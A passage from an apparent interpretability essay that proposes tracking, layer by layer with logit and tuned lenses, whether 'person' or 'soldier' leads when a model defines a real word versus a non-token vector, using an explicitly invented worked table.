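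Removing the late layers had a much smaller effect in GPT2-XL (from 42.0% to 44.6% with wrong examples) and in GPT-NeoX (from 45.2% to 46.1%). Stopping early sometimes helped even with correct examples, so copying can't be the only way late layers do harm. But Belrose and colleagues found the same rise and fall in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models with the tuned lens, so the pattern isn't an artefact of the logit lens.

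Here copying clearly overrides a better early answer, but the task differs considerably from completing a definition. The heads match inputs by meaning, which probably takes several layers to work out, and they can use dozens of misleading examples. In the definition, "person" appears once, and a head that copies it needs only the word itself or the "a" before it.

### "Person" against "soldier", layer by layer

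Since a model that knows "civilian" shouldn't end on "person", the testable version of the prediction about real words is that "person" leads "soldier" for a while and then falls behind. At each layer, let

$$m_\ell = z_{\text{person}}^{(\ell)} - z_{\text{soldier}}^{(\ell)}$$

A positive value means that "person" is ahead. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) used the same kind of margin to find when models start to favour one of two answers. Across 30 items, a preference appeared at a median layer of 4.5, well before a separate internal sign of commitment at layer 11, so two-word comparisons can evidently detect a preference early.

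Suppose that copying adds 3 to the margin, and that recalling the meaning of "civilian" subtracts 6. The totals are then −3 with "civilian" and 3 with the non-token, whichever happens first. In this invented example, only the layers in between reveal the order:

| Layer | Copying first: "civilian" | Copying first: non-token | Recall first: "civilian" | Recall first: non-token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
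| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 8 | −3 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| 10 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

If copying happens before recall, as the restated prediction says, "person" should rank above "soldier" in both prompts until recall reverses the order in one of them. If recall happens first, "soldier" should rank higher from layer 4 onward, and "person" should only narrow the gap in the last layers, much as the false labels did in GPT-J.

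The gap between the two prompts is useful as well:

$$G_\ell = m_\ell^{\text{non-token}} - m_\ell^{\text{civilian}}$$

If copying is equally strong in both prompts, it cancels out, and $G_\ell$ measures only the effect of having a real word. Halawi and colleagues placed the split between their two conditions at the layer where the accuracy gap reached half its final value. The final value of $G_\ell$ in the table is 6, so the same rule places recall at layer 8 if copying comes first and at layer 6 if recall comes first. Comparing prompts also removes much of the lens's bias, because a lens that always overrates "person" by 2 logits does so in both. The restated prediction is therefore easier to test than the claim that a non-token leads to an "early" choice, which depends on the lens and on what counts as early.

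### Reading the traces

The traces would support Schulz if "person" took the lead at about the same layer in both prompts, and lost it in the "civilian" prompt only once $G_\ell$ began to grow. An early lead alone wouldn't show copying, because "person" is much more common than "soldier" and might lead early for that reason. The experimenter should therefore repeat the reading with attention to the earlier "person" blocked. If the early lead disappears, it came from copying. If it stays, the model starts with a common noun, which is also a simple pattern but not repetition.

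If "soldier" led from the start with "civilian" and "person" gained only in the last layers, Schulz would be wrong about the order. The core of the fallback hypothesis would survive, since it needs only the final sum to favour "person" when recall contributes nothing, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. (In a real model the order matters somewhat, because later layers respond to what earlier ones have written.)

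A late rise in "person" that appears only with the non-token would be more damaging, because weaker competition could not fully explain it. A trace in which "member" leads through the middle layers and "person" overtakes it near the end would also be a problem for Schulz, because the model would already have a generic answer for the missing fact and late copying would be replacing it.

The test would be inconclusive if the two lenses put the crossover on opposite sides of the point where $G_\ell$ grows, or if all the margins stayed near zero until the last two layers. As with attention blocking, the result should also hold for several random vectors and for "amateur" and "foreigner".

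GPT-2-small is the easiest model to start with, because researchers already know many of its copying heads and the logit lens works reasonably well on the GPT-2 family. But it has only twelve layers, and several of those heads are in neighbouring layers, so copying and recall may be too close together to separate. Pythia 12b has 36 layers and also produced "a person who is not a person", but for a vector at distance 100, far outside the range of real tokens. The first step with Pythia would be to find a vector of ordinary length that gives the same output.
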